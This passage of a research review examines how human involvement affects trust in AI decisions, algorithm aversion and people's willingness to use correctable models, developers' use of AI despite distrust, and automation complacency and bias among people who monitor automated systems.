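The effect of mentioning a human also depends on whether people already assume one is there. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024), many respondents preferred an autonomous bus to an autonomous truck because they thought the bus would still have a driver, though the description did not mention one. People who assume this learn nothing new from an explicit assurance, so an experiment that compares "AI with a human" with plain "AI" may understate how much they care about having a human there.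 The effect will probably be bigger if the plain "AI" description states that no human is present.

Human involvement can increase trust in an AI decision even when it comes too early for the person to catch a mistake in that decision. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) reports that when AI made the decision, participants trusted it more if people had trained the model than if an automated method had. When a human made the decision, the method of training made no difference. The researchers concluded that a human matters "*somewhere* in the process".

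Trust also depends on what people are told about the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) compared government work done entirely by officials with work in which AI assisted them. When the description stressed the tangible benefits of AI in routine tasks, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. In three other AI conditions, trust was lower than for officials alone. Officials were involved in every condition, so the presence of a human cannot explain these differences.

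### Who decides, and how much is at stake

Aoki's respondents were told that humans remained in the decision loop. Those in Reis and colleagues' 2024 experiment were told that a doctor revised what a chatbot had written, which makes the doctor sound more like an editor than the person in charge. Reis and colleagues suggest that this framing may be pivotal, citing a study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when they knew that the decision unequivocally remained with humans. This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two experiments can't establish it because they also differed in country, subject and question.

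Involving a human may also make people more confident in the morality of a decision but less confident in the competence behind it. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) varied whether an expert on an ethical decision was a human or an AI, and whether the expert advised or decided. Participants thought the human more morally trustworthy but less capable. If patients think the same way, a doctor's review could reassure them about the intentions behind the advice without making them more confident that it is correct.

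People usually prefer human decision-makers, but they sometimes prefer algorithms for prediction tasks. The review that describes Aoki's study also covers work by Kennedy and colleagues on forecasts of geopolitical events and reoffending. Respondents gave algorithms more weight than human experts, and gave an expert more weight if the expert had seen an algorithm's advice. They still seemed to want a trained person involved. In an American experiment by Yalcin and colleagues, however, people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to a court that used an algorithm. Emotional complications reduced trust in the algorithmic judge, but technical complications did not.

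In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara likewise found that people in Britain and Japan were fairly open to AI in routine administration but less supportive of it in other public-service work. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) tested stakes and human involvement together. Its 43 participants used a self-service kiosk for tasks that included a low-stakes identity-card renewal, while researchers secretly played the part of the AI. Neither the stakes nor the way human and AI shared the work had a statistically significant effect on the ratings. Forty-three people are probably too few to detect effects as small as those in the medical experiments, so this is weak evidence that human involvement makes no difference. In interviews, people said they valued meaningful human involvement, a chance to discuss the decision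 and a way to appeal.

### What people want, and how researchers ask

One of the largest recent studies tested how people weigh a human's presence against other safeguards. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth would photograph the rash, and an AI model would give a first diagnosis. Respondents chose one visit from each of six pairs and rated their trust in both diagnoses from 1 to 5. The visits varied at random in six features, including how well the AI performed, whether regulators had approved it and whether a clinician was present during the visit.

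Having a clinician involved raised the probability that people would choose a visit by 18.4 percentage points (interval 17.3 to 19.5). People chose one visit from each pair, and about half of the visits had a clinician, so they chose roughly 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration raised the probability by 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital raised it by 7.8.

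The AI's own performance mattered more than a clinician's presence. Compared with an AI that did worse than a general practitioner, an AI that matched one gained 19.1 points, about as much as having a clinician present, and an AI that outperformed a specialist gained 32.5. Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern.

People do want a clinician present, but they weren't told that the clinician would look at the AI's diagnosis. Bracic and colleagues treat presence as a stand-in for oversight, but respondents may have wanted somebody to examine the rash and answer questions. The analysis also averages the effect of each feature over all the others, so we cannot tell whether people wanted the clinician less when the AI outperformed a specialist, which is when a clinician who overrules the AI is most likely to make the diagnosis worse.

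People also want more than a human in the loop when a government uses AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews research on public attitudes, including a 2024 Portuguese survey in which transparency and strong regulation were the most important factors in building trust in AI in public administration. Other research in the review suggests that more human involvement, together with a way to appeal, could improve citizens' views.

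Ratings and choices don't always agree. At the end of Reis and colleagues' second 2024 study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Of those who believed it came from a doctor, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for AI and 22.9% for a doctor with AI. The differences from the doctor group could be due to chance, so the labels that lowered ratings had no clear effect on whether participants saved the link. Research on empathy can show the opposite mismatch, as the title *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates.

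Human involvement may improve perceived fairness less than it improves trust. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that the mere presence of human oversight may not make a decision seem fairer. This is compatible with Aoki's result, because a job applicant can believe that a recruiter reads every rejection and still think that the recruiter and the algorithm share a prejudice.

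### Reassurance and warranted trust

Trust is warranted when a process is as reliable as the person who trusts it believes. In a label experiment, every group judges the same advice, so trust can rise but accuracy cannot. This design works well for measuring the label's effect on trust, but a higher rating cannot show that the human improved anything.

Suppose a health service's chatbot gets 5% of its replies wrong, and a doctor reviews each reply before the patient sees it. A doctor who corrects 80% of the errors and adds none leaves 1% of the replies wrong. A doctor who has 20 seconds per reply and corrects only 10% of the errors leaves 4.5% wrong. In both cases the service can truthfully tell patients that all its responses are "reviewed by a licensed medical doctor", the phrase Reis and colleagues used. Patients would have no reason to trust the careful service more, so a service that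 measured only trust would have no reason to pay for the extra time.

Reviewers often lack time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve each decision start to approve without checking when there are many cases. Participants in these experiments learn that a human is involved, but they seldom learn how often the human intervenes, let alone how often the human is right to intervene.

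A patient can still reasonably take some comfort from a doctor's review. If the AI is mediocre, even a hurried doctor will probably help on balance. But a patient who doesn't know the AI's error rate can't tell whether the AI has become so accurate that the review does more harm than good.

Distrust can be unwarranted too. Readers of the 2025 advertisements became less willing to see a doctor who used AI for diagnosis, yet doctors in the Lahore trial did far better with a language model than without one. The trial used written cases, and readers can't tell from an advertisement how well a particular doctor uses AI. Still, some patients who avoid such doctors will probably get worse diagnoses.

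A doctor's revisions can improve how a text reads, even if telling readers that a doctor revised it earns little credit. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, thirty healthcare professionals rated texts about end-of-life care. They gave high empathy scores to an estimated 85.2% of the AI drafts that physicians had actually revised, compared with 43.0% of the texts by physicians alone and 42.1% of those by AI alone. The ratings, all from one hospital, measured empathy, so they don't establish that the revised texts were more accurate.

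A better experiment would tell everybody that a doctor reviews the AI's answers, then tell one group that she caught nine in ten errors in a test and another that she caught one in ten. If trust barely differed between the groups, it would depend mainly on the doctor's presence. There is some reason to expect a difference, since Bracic and colleagues' respondents paid close attention to performance when they had information about it. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients rarely get this information in ordinary care.

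People also have reasons besides accuracy to want a human involved. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, several participants valued human oversight for accountability as well as reassurance. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that it also matters whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. A claimant who has lost a benefit, for example, needs an official who will hear her objection and has the authority to restore the payment. An official who approved the AI's decision before she knew about it may be unable to do either.

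## Does working with AI, or being able to correct it, speed adoption?

People who use AI at work can often correct its output. Randomised experiments show that being able to do so makes people more willing to use an imperfect system, even when the corrections they can make are too small to matter much. Experience of working with AI helps less. In several experiments, people lost confidence in a system after seeing it make mistakes, and software developers now use AI tools more than they did but trust them less.

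### Seeing a model make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm that forecasts better than the available human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments testing whether seeing the algorithm err causes this reluctance. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business-school admissions officers. They read short profiles of real past applicants and predicted how well each had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

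The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answers, one watched the model make 15, one did both, and one skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

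People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

The same thing happened when 410 people online ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. Because some similar studies had found weaker results, Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,036 people and confirmed the finding. Among those who had seen the model outperform human forecasts, the effect was statistically significant only in the larger experiment. Another 354 people, who chose between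 the model and a stranger's forecasts, also turned away from the model after seeing it perform, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

These experiments also measured confidence, which is close to trust. In the admissions task, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. In a statistical analysis, this loss of confidence accounted for part of the fall in use. This doesn't establish that trust drives use, because participants rated their confidence after making their choice, and someone who had just bet on herself had a reason to rate the model lower. Confidence also failed to predict use among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most of whom bet on the human.

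Part of the reason may be that people believe machines don't improve. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. A 2020 review by Burton and colleagues, summarised in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), lists five causes of algorithm aversion, including false expectations and a lack of perceived control. The second is fairly easy for a designer to change.

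### A small power to correct

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model's forecasts if they could change them. In a laboratory, 288 people predicted the percentiles of 20 real students on a mathematics test. All were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less, and a dollar less for each further 5 percentiles. Some had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts. Others could adjust the model's forecasts within set limits if they chose it.

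A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how tight the limit was. An earlier version of the paper also had an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked states by number of airline passengers.

| Task | Changes allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| Students, online | None | 47% |
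| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |
| Airlines, online | None | 47% |
| | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts | 77% |
| | Up to 5 ranks on each | 75% |

The tightest limit let people move each of the model's forecasts by at most two percentiles. Moving every forecast by the full two percentiles, always in the right direction, would cut the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. Yet this limit raised the share of people who chose the model by 21 points, almost as much as a ten-percentile limit did. Those who chose the model under the two-percentile limit moved its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some say over the result and cared little how much they had.

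People are more willing to use a system they can correct, which supports one part of the case for human-AI collaboration. Another part is weaker, because their willingness doesn't depend on whether their corrections do much good. A firm could therefore raise uptake with a control that catches almost no errors.

In the two student experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate than people who couldn't, because more of them used the model, although their adjustments often made its forecasts worse. In the airline experiment, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount chose the model far more often than those who could change none, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore favour letting people adjust every forecast a little over letting them replace some entirely.

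That advice depends on people having no information that the model lacks, which was true in these experiments. A 2009 study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and others, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that experts' large adjustments reduced error but their small ones did not. A planner who knows that a customer is about to cancel an order needs to make a large change, which a tight limit would prevent.

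### Does the effect last?

Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people would choose a model after using it. In an online experiment with 818 people, participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how large their errors had been, and chose a method for ten more. In the first round, some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. For the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were willing to use the model without being able to change it, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use the forecasts unchanged.

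People who could adjust the model were also more satisfied with the process. They ended up more confident in the model's forecasts than in their own, while people who had to use it unchanged ended up more confident in themselves. Control was assigned at random, so it must have caused these differences. But it raised both trust and use, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the added trust led to the added use. The second choice also came only minutes after the first, and we don't know whether the effect would last over months of work.

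Most participants preferred to keep some control in the second round, whichever method they had used in the first. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred a stranger's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish for control is not specific to machines. An approval or editing step may reassure users of an AI agent for the same reason that managers like to amend a junior colleague's draft.

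Replications by other researchers have mostly supported the original findings. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested the same idea with a different prediction task, which is known as a conceptual replication. Its results suggest that a tangible sense of control may do more to overcome aversion than showing people how the model works. A separate paper, *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, compares control over a model's output with control over its training. It repeated the test of output control on two online platforms and only partly confirmed the original findings. The basic effect has good experimental support, but its size may depend on the task and the participants.

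### People who prefer algorithms

People often don't dislike algorithms from the start, which makes algorithm aversion a less serious obstacle to adoption. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. They measured the weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted completely).

When 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice, they moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The pattern was similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and of whether one person would find another attractive (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers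 expected people to favour human advice.

In another experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate of a state's airline traffic would determine their bonus. Among those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between an algorithm and themselves.

Nobody in these studies had seen the algorithm make a mistake, so the results are compatible with the experiments on aversion. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, people who had not seen any errors also tended to favour the model or to be indifferent. On the airline task, 66% of Logg and colleagues' participants chose the algorithm over themselves when they had no information about its accuracy. When Dietvorst and colleagues told people that a model for the same task was off by 4.3 ranks on average, 47% chose it. The comparison is rough because the payments and the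 number of forecasts also differed, so the disclosure may not account for the whole gap.

People can prefer algorithms to other people and still rely on algorithms too little. Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people. The best policy was to adopt its answer outright, a weight of 1, but participants gave it an average weight of 0.34.

Professionals may be the hardest to persuade. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national-security specialists, mostly US government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public on the same forecasts. The specialists heavily discounted all advice, whatever its supposed source, and forecast less accurately than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. Military training does not seem to add to this reluctance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a group from the United States Military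 Academy at West Point with the general public on identifying aircraft, and found that they rejected correct advice at nearly equal rates (44.4% and 45.1%). Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

### Errors by generative AI

The systems in those experiments produced single numbers. A language model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks easier, so its users have to guess what it will do next. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how such failures affect use. In the study, 577 American adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written instruction. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

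Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them, so the bids measure willingness to rely on the tool better than a questionnaire would.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. More errors made people less willing to use the tool, but they didn't abandon it. In fact they reacted less than the odds would justify. If the tool went on failing at the same rate, a chance to use it would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 respectively, a drop of 20 cents where the bids dropped by 6. The people who had seen the fewest errors undervalued the tool most. (They had to write their own instructions, so they may have doubted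 their own skill as well as the tool's.)

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage than failures on hard ones, because they make a system look unpredictable. The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If the result holds in other work, a tool that fails on tasks people find easy may be no harder to introduce than one that fails on tasks people find hard. But participants never chose between the tool and a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would forgive the same errors more readily in a human.

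### More use and less trust among developers

Software developers are using AI tools more even as their trust in them slips, which suggests that trust isn't necessary for adoption. More than 49,000 people in 177 countries answered the 2025 edition of the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 47.1% used AI tools daily, 17.7% weekly and 13.7% monthly or less often, while 5.3% planned to start and 16.2% neither used them nor planned to. In total, 84% used the tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier.

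Over the same year, the share of developers who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports. The share who trusted it fell from 43% to 33%, according to Rowe (2025), in *Survey*. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) also quotes a second pair of Stack Overflow figures, a fall from 40% to 29%, which is about the same decline from a lower starting level. Only 3% highly trusted the output.

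About 78% of developers used AI and 46% distrusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of all respondents used AI despite distrusting it. The share would be higher unless every non-user also distrusted AI.

The survey's weaknesses matter more for trends than for this overlap. Respondents choose to take part, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that in 2025 Stack Overflow changed its question about use from yes or no to how often people used the tools. Part of the apparent rise in use could come from the new wording. Different people also answer each year, so a drop in trust could reflect developers' experience or a change in who responded. Rowe's reading, that developers trust the tools less as they gain experience with them, is plausible, but testing it would require a study that follows the same people.

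### Why people use what they don't trust

The simplest explanation is that the tools are useful. If a correct suggestion saves a programmer 12 minutes and a wrong one takes her 6 minutes to test and discard, she gains time as long as more than a third of the suggestions are correct. At 60% she saves almost 5 minutes per suggestion on average, though she would be right to distrust each one. A developer who can run the code before accepting it doesn't need to trust it much. The calculation doesn't hold if she misses errors, and ADTmag reports that developers complain of plausible output that compiles but still wastes their time.

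Her employer may also require the tool or set targets that assume it, in which case use will rise whatever she thinks of its accuracy. A firm that fears its competitors are moving faster may set such targets without much evidence that the tool helps. People could then keep using it out of habit after the original reason has gone. The Stack Overflow figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because each predicts rising use with or without trust. If an employer withdrew its mandate, use should fall if it depended on the mandate, but not if it depended on the tool's usefulness.

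Trust may also result from use. The White House assumed this when it hoped that federal use of AI would increase public trust in it. The experiments provide randomised evidence that experience changes trust, but the direction depends on the experience. Watching a model err lowered people's confidence in it, while working with a model they could adjust left them more confident in it than in themselves. Measuring trust before people had access to a system, and then recording who adopted it, would show which came first. It would not rule out other causes, since a programmer who expects a tool to be useful may both trust it more and adopt it sooner.

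### From users to organisations

In *Building trust to scale AI*, a McKinsey interview, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says that adoption "has moved faster than confidence" and that the gap affects how quickly AI can scale. His company sells to businesses that use AI, so he has an interest in saying this. His own survey found that individual developers adopted the tools anyway. Because it surveyed individuals, it can't show whether their employers would have expanded their use of AI faster if developers had trusted the tools more.

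Older research suggests that organisations can be slow to use algorithms that would help them. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms by Sanders and Manrodt, in which many firms did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made smaller errors. In a 2009 survey by Vrieze and Grove, 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for clinical predictions. Neither finding shows that distrust kept people from using algorithms. A firm may lack the data or staff to run a model, and the firms with smaller errors may be better managed in other ways.

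The experiments on control studied individuals, and none tested whether human oversight makes an organisation adopt AI agents sooner. The effect may not carry over to organisations. A participant who adjusted a forecast spent only a few seconds doing so, but a firm that requires approval of every payment has to pay the people who approve them, and that cost could delay adoption or make the agent not worth buying. The person who decides to buy an agent is also usually not the person who will be able to correct it. A finance director might value an approval step because it limits her liability, even if the clerks who have to use it find it tedious.

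Adjusting a forecast also differs from approving an action. Dietvorst and colleagues let participants change a number to one they preferred, but someone supervising an agent may only be able to accept or reject what it proposes, and rejecting it can mean doing the whole task themselves.

A supplier of AI agents could directly test whether being able to correct them speeds adoption. It could offer randomly chosen customers a version that lets staff correct each action, offer others a version with only automatic checks, and compare how many in each group buy it, renew it and extend it to more work over a year. It would also have to audit the agents' work, because a control that barely improves the results can still make people more willing to use a system.

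## Why do people stop checking reliable automation?

Being able to correct an AI agent doesn't help if people stop looking for its mistakes. Decades before language models existed, psychologists studying cockpits and control rooms found that people with other things to do often miss failures in automation that works steadily. This is partly inattention, but it may also be partly a sensible use of time.

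### The operator's leftover jobs

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can, often because they consider operators unreliable, and leave the remaining jobs to the operators. One of these jobs is taking control when the automation fails. But an operator who has spent months only watching is out of practice and lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that feel, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

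Bainbridge thought that monitoring a computer properly could be impossible, even though it seems easier than taking over from one. A firm installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer works faster and weighs more variables than the operator can, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A good automatic controller also hides a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Making the operator keep a log may not help, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

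Bainbridge drew on other people's research and did no experiment of her own. She relied on Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, for her claims about the limits of attention. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than half an hour when very little happens. This is too strong, since people who miss more signals still catch some, but the decline is a good reason not to make anyone keep watch for a whole shift.

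### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes its results as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people operated a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives the details of what appears to be the first of these experiments.

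The study's 24 participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges. The gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. The software corrected most of them, but when it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault from the pointer and press a key. For some participants, the software always corrected the same share of faults, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. All participants knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

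During the first ten minutes, the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly. After that, people whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more of its failures, and from the fifth block they caught more than 80%. The detection rate stayed low for people whose software had constant reliability. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but did not catch up.

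Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on fixed first impressions. A person forms a view of a device on first meeting it, and if the device goes on behaving in the same way, she has no occasion to revise that view. People whose software missed seven faults in every ten minutes did no better than people whose software missed two, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. (With so few participants, a modest difference between these two groups could have escaped notice.)

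The effect disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability was constant. This may not contradict Mackworth, because each session lasted only about as long as Bainbridge thought people could keep watching.

### Missing prompts and wrong instructions

Some automation also gives people instructions. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 students, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick and pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had a computerised aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. These students knew that the aid could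 be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average number | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Correct, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid noticed 59% of the unannounced events, compared with 97% for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the first group, but her averages imply 59%.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the experiment to the aviation industry. The word "Blindly" slightly overstates the result, since the students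 rejected about a third of the wrong instructions.

The aid still raised the overall score by five points. The same mix of benefits and errors occurs in medicine. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research with a focus on clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians. Most studies found that the software improved overall performance, but they often overlooked the new errors it could introduce.

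The students in Skitka's study also added little to the aid's accuracy. The aid was right on 88 events, and the students using it were right on 88.7 on average. They responded correctly to 94% of the events the aid got right and 47% of those it got wrong. Under the formula for a reviewer's accuracy, a person with those rates does worse than the aid alone once the aid is right more than about 89% of the time.

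The aid flagged 94% of events, but its users estimated that it flagged 81%, so excessive faith in it doesn't seem to explain why they relied on it so heavily. Users who said that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. However, they answered after the flights and may have been explaining their own mistakes.

In another experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. Having a monitoring partner, being told to verify the aid's instructions, and seeing the word "Verify" with each instruction made no significant difference to either kind of error. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This may be because an instruction gives people an occasion to check, while nothing prompts them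 to check when the aid fails to announce an event.

### Where attention goes

In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that attention underlies both complacency and automation bias. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention among them. If one seems to run well without her, she gives more attention to the tasks she has to do by hand, and each hour without trouble makes this seem safer. This explains why people in the 1993 experiments monitored the gauges well when they had nothing else to do. In the reviewers' view, experts have the same problem, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

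Skitka's results fit the explanation less well. If the aid's users had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the other students, but there was no significant difference. Both groups also reported the same effort. Tracking scores varied a lot between students, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

People can also look at the right information without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes cases of "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people followed incorrect automation even though they had opened enough information to see that it was wrong. So a record that a clerk opened an invoice doesn't prove that she took in the amount.

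### Rare errors

Better automation makes errors rarer, and people tend to overlook rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't prevent this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport security staff.

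One explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

People may also demand more evidence before they report a rare target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in the searcher's criterion. Some shift is reasonable. Let *p* be the share of images that contain a target. A searcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should report a target only if what she sees is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely with a target present as without one. That ratio is 1 if half the images contain a target, but 99 if only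 one in a hundred does. At 99, she will miss faint targets even if she is paying full attention. In a hospital or an airport, a miss is usually far worse than a false alarm, so the criterion should be lower than this formula gives.

When errors are rarer, people are more likely to miss each one, but they may miss fewer in total. At Wolfe's rates, a person searching 1,000 images misses 35 targets if 500 of the images contain one, and 3 if only 10 do. Similarly, when a firm's agent improves, the clerk who checks its work may catch a smaller share of the errors, but the ledger may still be more accurate than before.

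### When is a check worth five minutes?

Checking costs time, so it can be right to skip it. Let *e* be the probability that a piece of work contains an error, *d* the probability that a check finds the error, *C* the cost of the check, and *L* the extra cost of an error that nobody catches. A check pays only if

*e* · *d* · *L* > *C*.

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its entries wrong, and a clerk who spends five minutes checking an entry has a 50% chance of finding any error in it. Each check has a 1% chance of catching an error (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01), so it is worth her time only if catching an error saves more than 500 minutes of work, or over eight hours. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.5%, the threshold rises to 2,000 minutes. If the clerk's chance of finding an error also drops to 30% because errors are rarer, the threshold rises to about 3,300 minutes. It is higher still if she sometimes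 changes correct entries into wrong ones.

A clerk who understands this will check selectively. She should approve a stationery bill unread if charging it to the wrong account would take only 20 minutes to fix at the end of the year, but open the invoice when a payment of 40,000 euros might go to the wrong supplier. A complacent clerk approves both without looking. Large payments are a small part of the work, so an observer who counted only how many invoices each clerk opened might struggle to distinguish the two.

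The clerk and her employer weigh checking differently, because she spends the five minutes but the firm bears most of the loss from a missed error. If her manager judges her by entries per hour, it may be reasonable for her to stop checking payments that the firm would want her to check, and reminding her to concentrate would not change that.

Checking also shows how often the agent makes errors. Suppose the clerk checks five entries a day, even though the errors she catches don't justify the time. If 2% of entries are wrong and she finds half of the errors she looks for, she will find one about every 20 working days. If a software update raises the error rate to 10%, she will find one about every four days and can start checking more. If she checked nothing, she would keep relying on the old error rate.

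### Who decides what is too little checking?

Nobody can tell whether someone is complacent without knowing how much monitoring the system warrants, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000. They pointed out that a person with several tasks has to look away from each one to attend to the others, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention in the best possible way. A missed failure therefore doesn't show that she was complacent.

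The objection applies to the 1993 experiments. In the version that the 1992 report describes, each fault lasted ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half of the faults, and catching them all would take six glances a minute while also steering and pumping fuel. The researchers told participants to focus on those two tasks because the software was monitoring the gauges, but also to catch whatever the software missed. They didn't say how much worse participants' steering could get as a result.

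Even so, good time management doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups. People whose software varied had the same tasks and instructions, and they caught far more failures without doing significantly worse at tracking, so the others could presumably have done the same. Watching unpredictable software more closely may still be reasonable, because its reliability could drop at any moment. But people whose software always missed seven faults in every ten minutes also did poorly, even though they had plenty to gain from watching it. For them, at least, complacency seems the better explanation.

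A stronger test would use a task in which the researcher knows exactly which readings a person needs to verify the automation's answer. The researcher could then count how many of those readings the person opened and see how far they fell short of a full check, even when the automation made no mistakes. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the person took in what they read, or whether a full check was worth their time.

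### From gauges to language models

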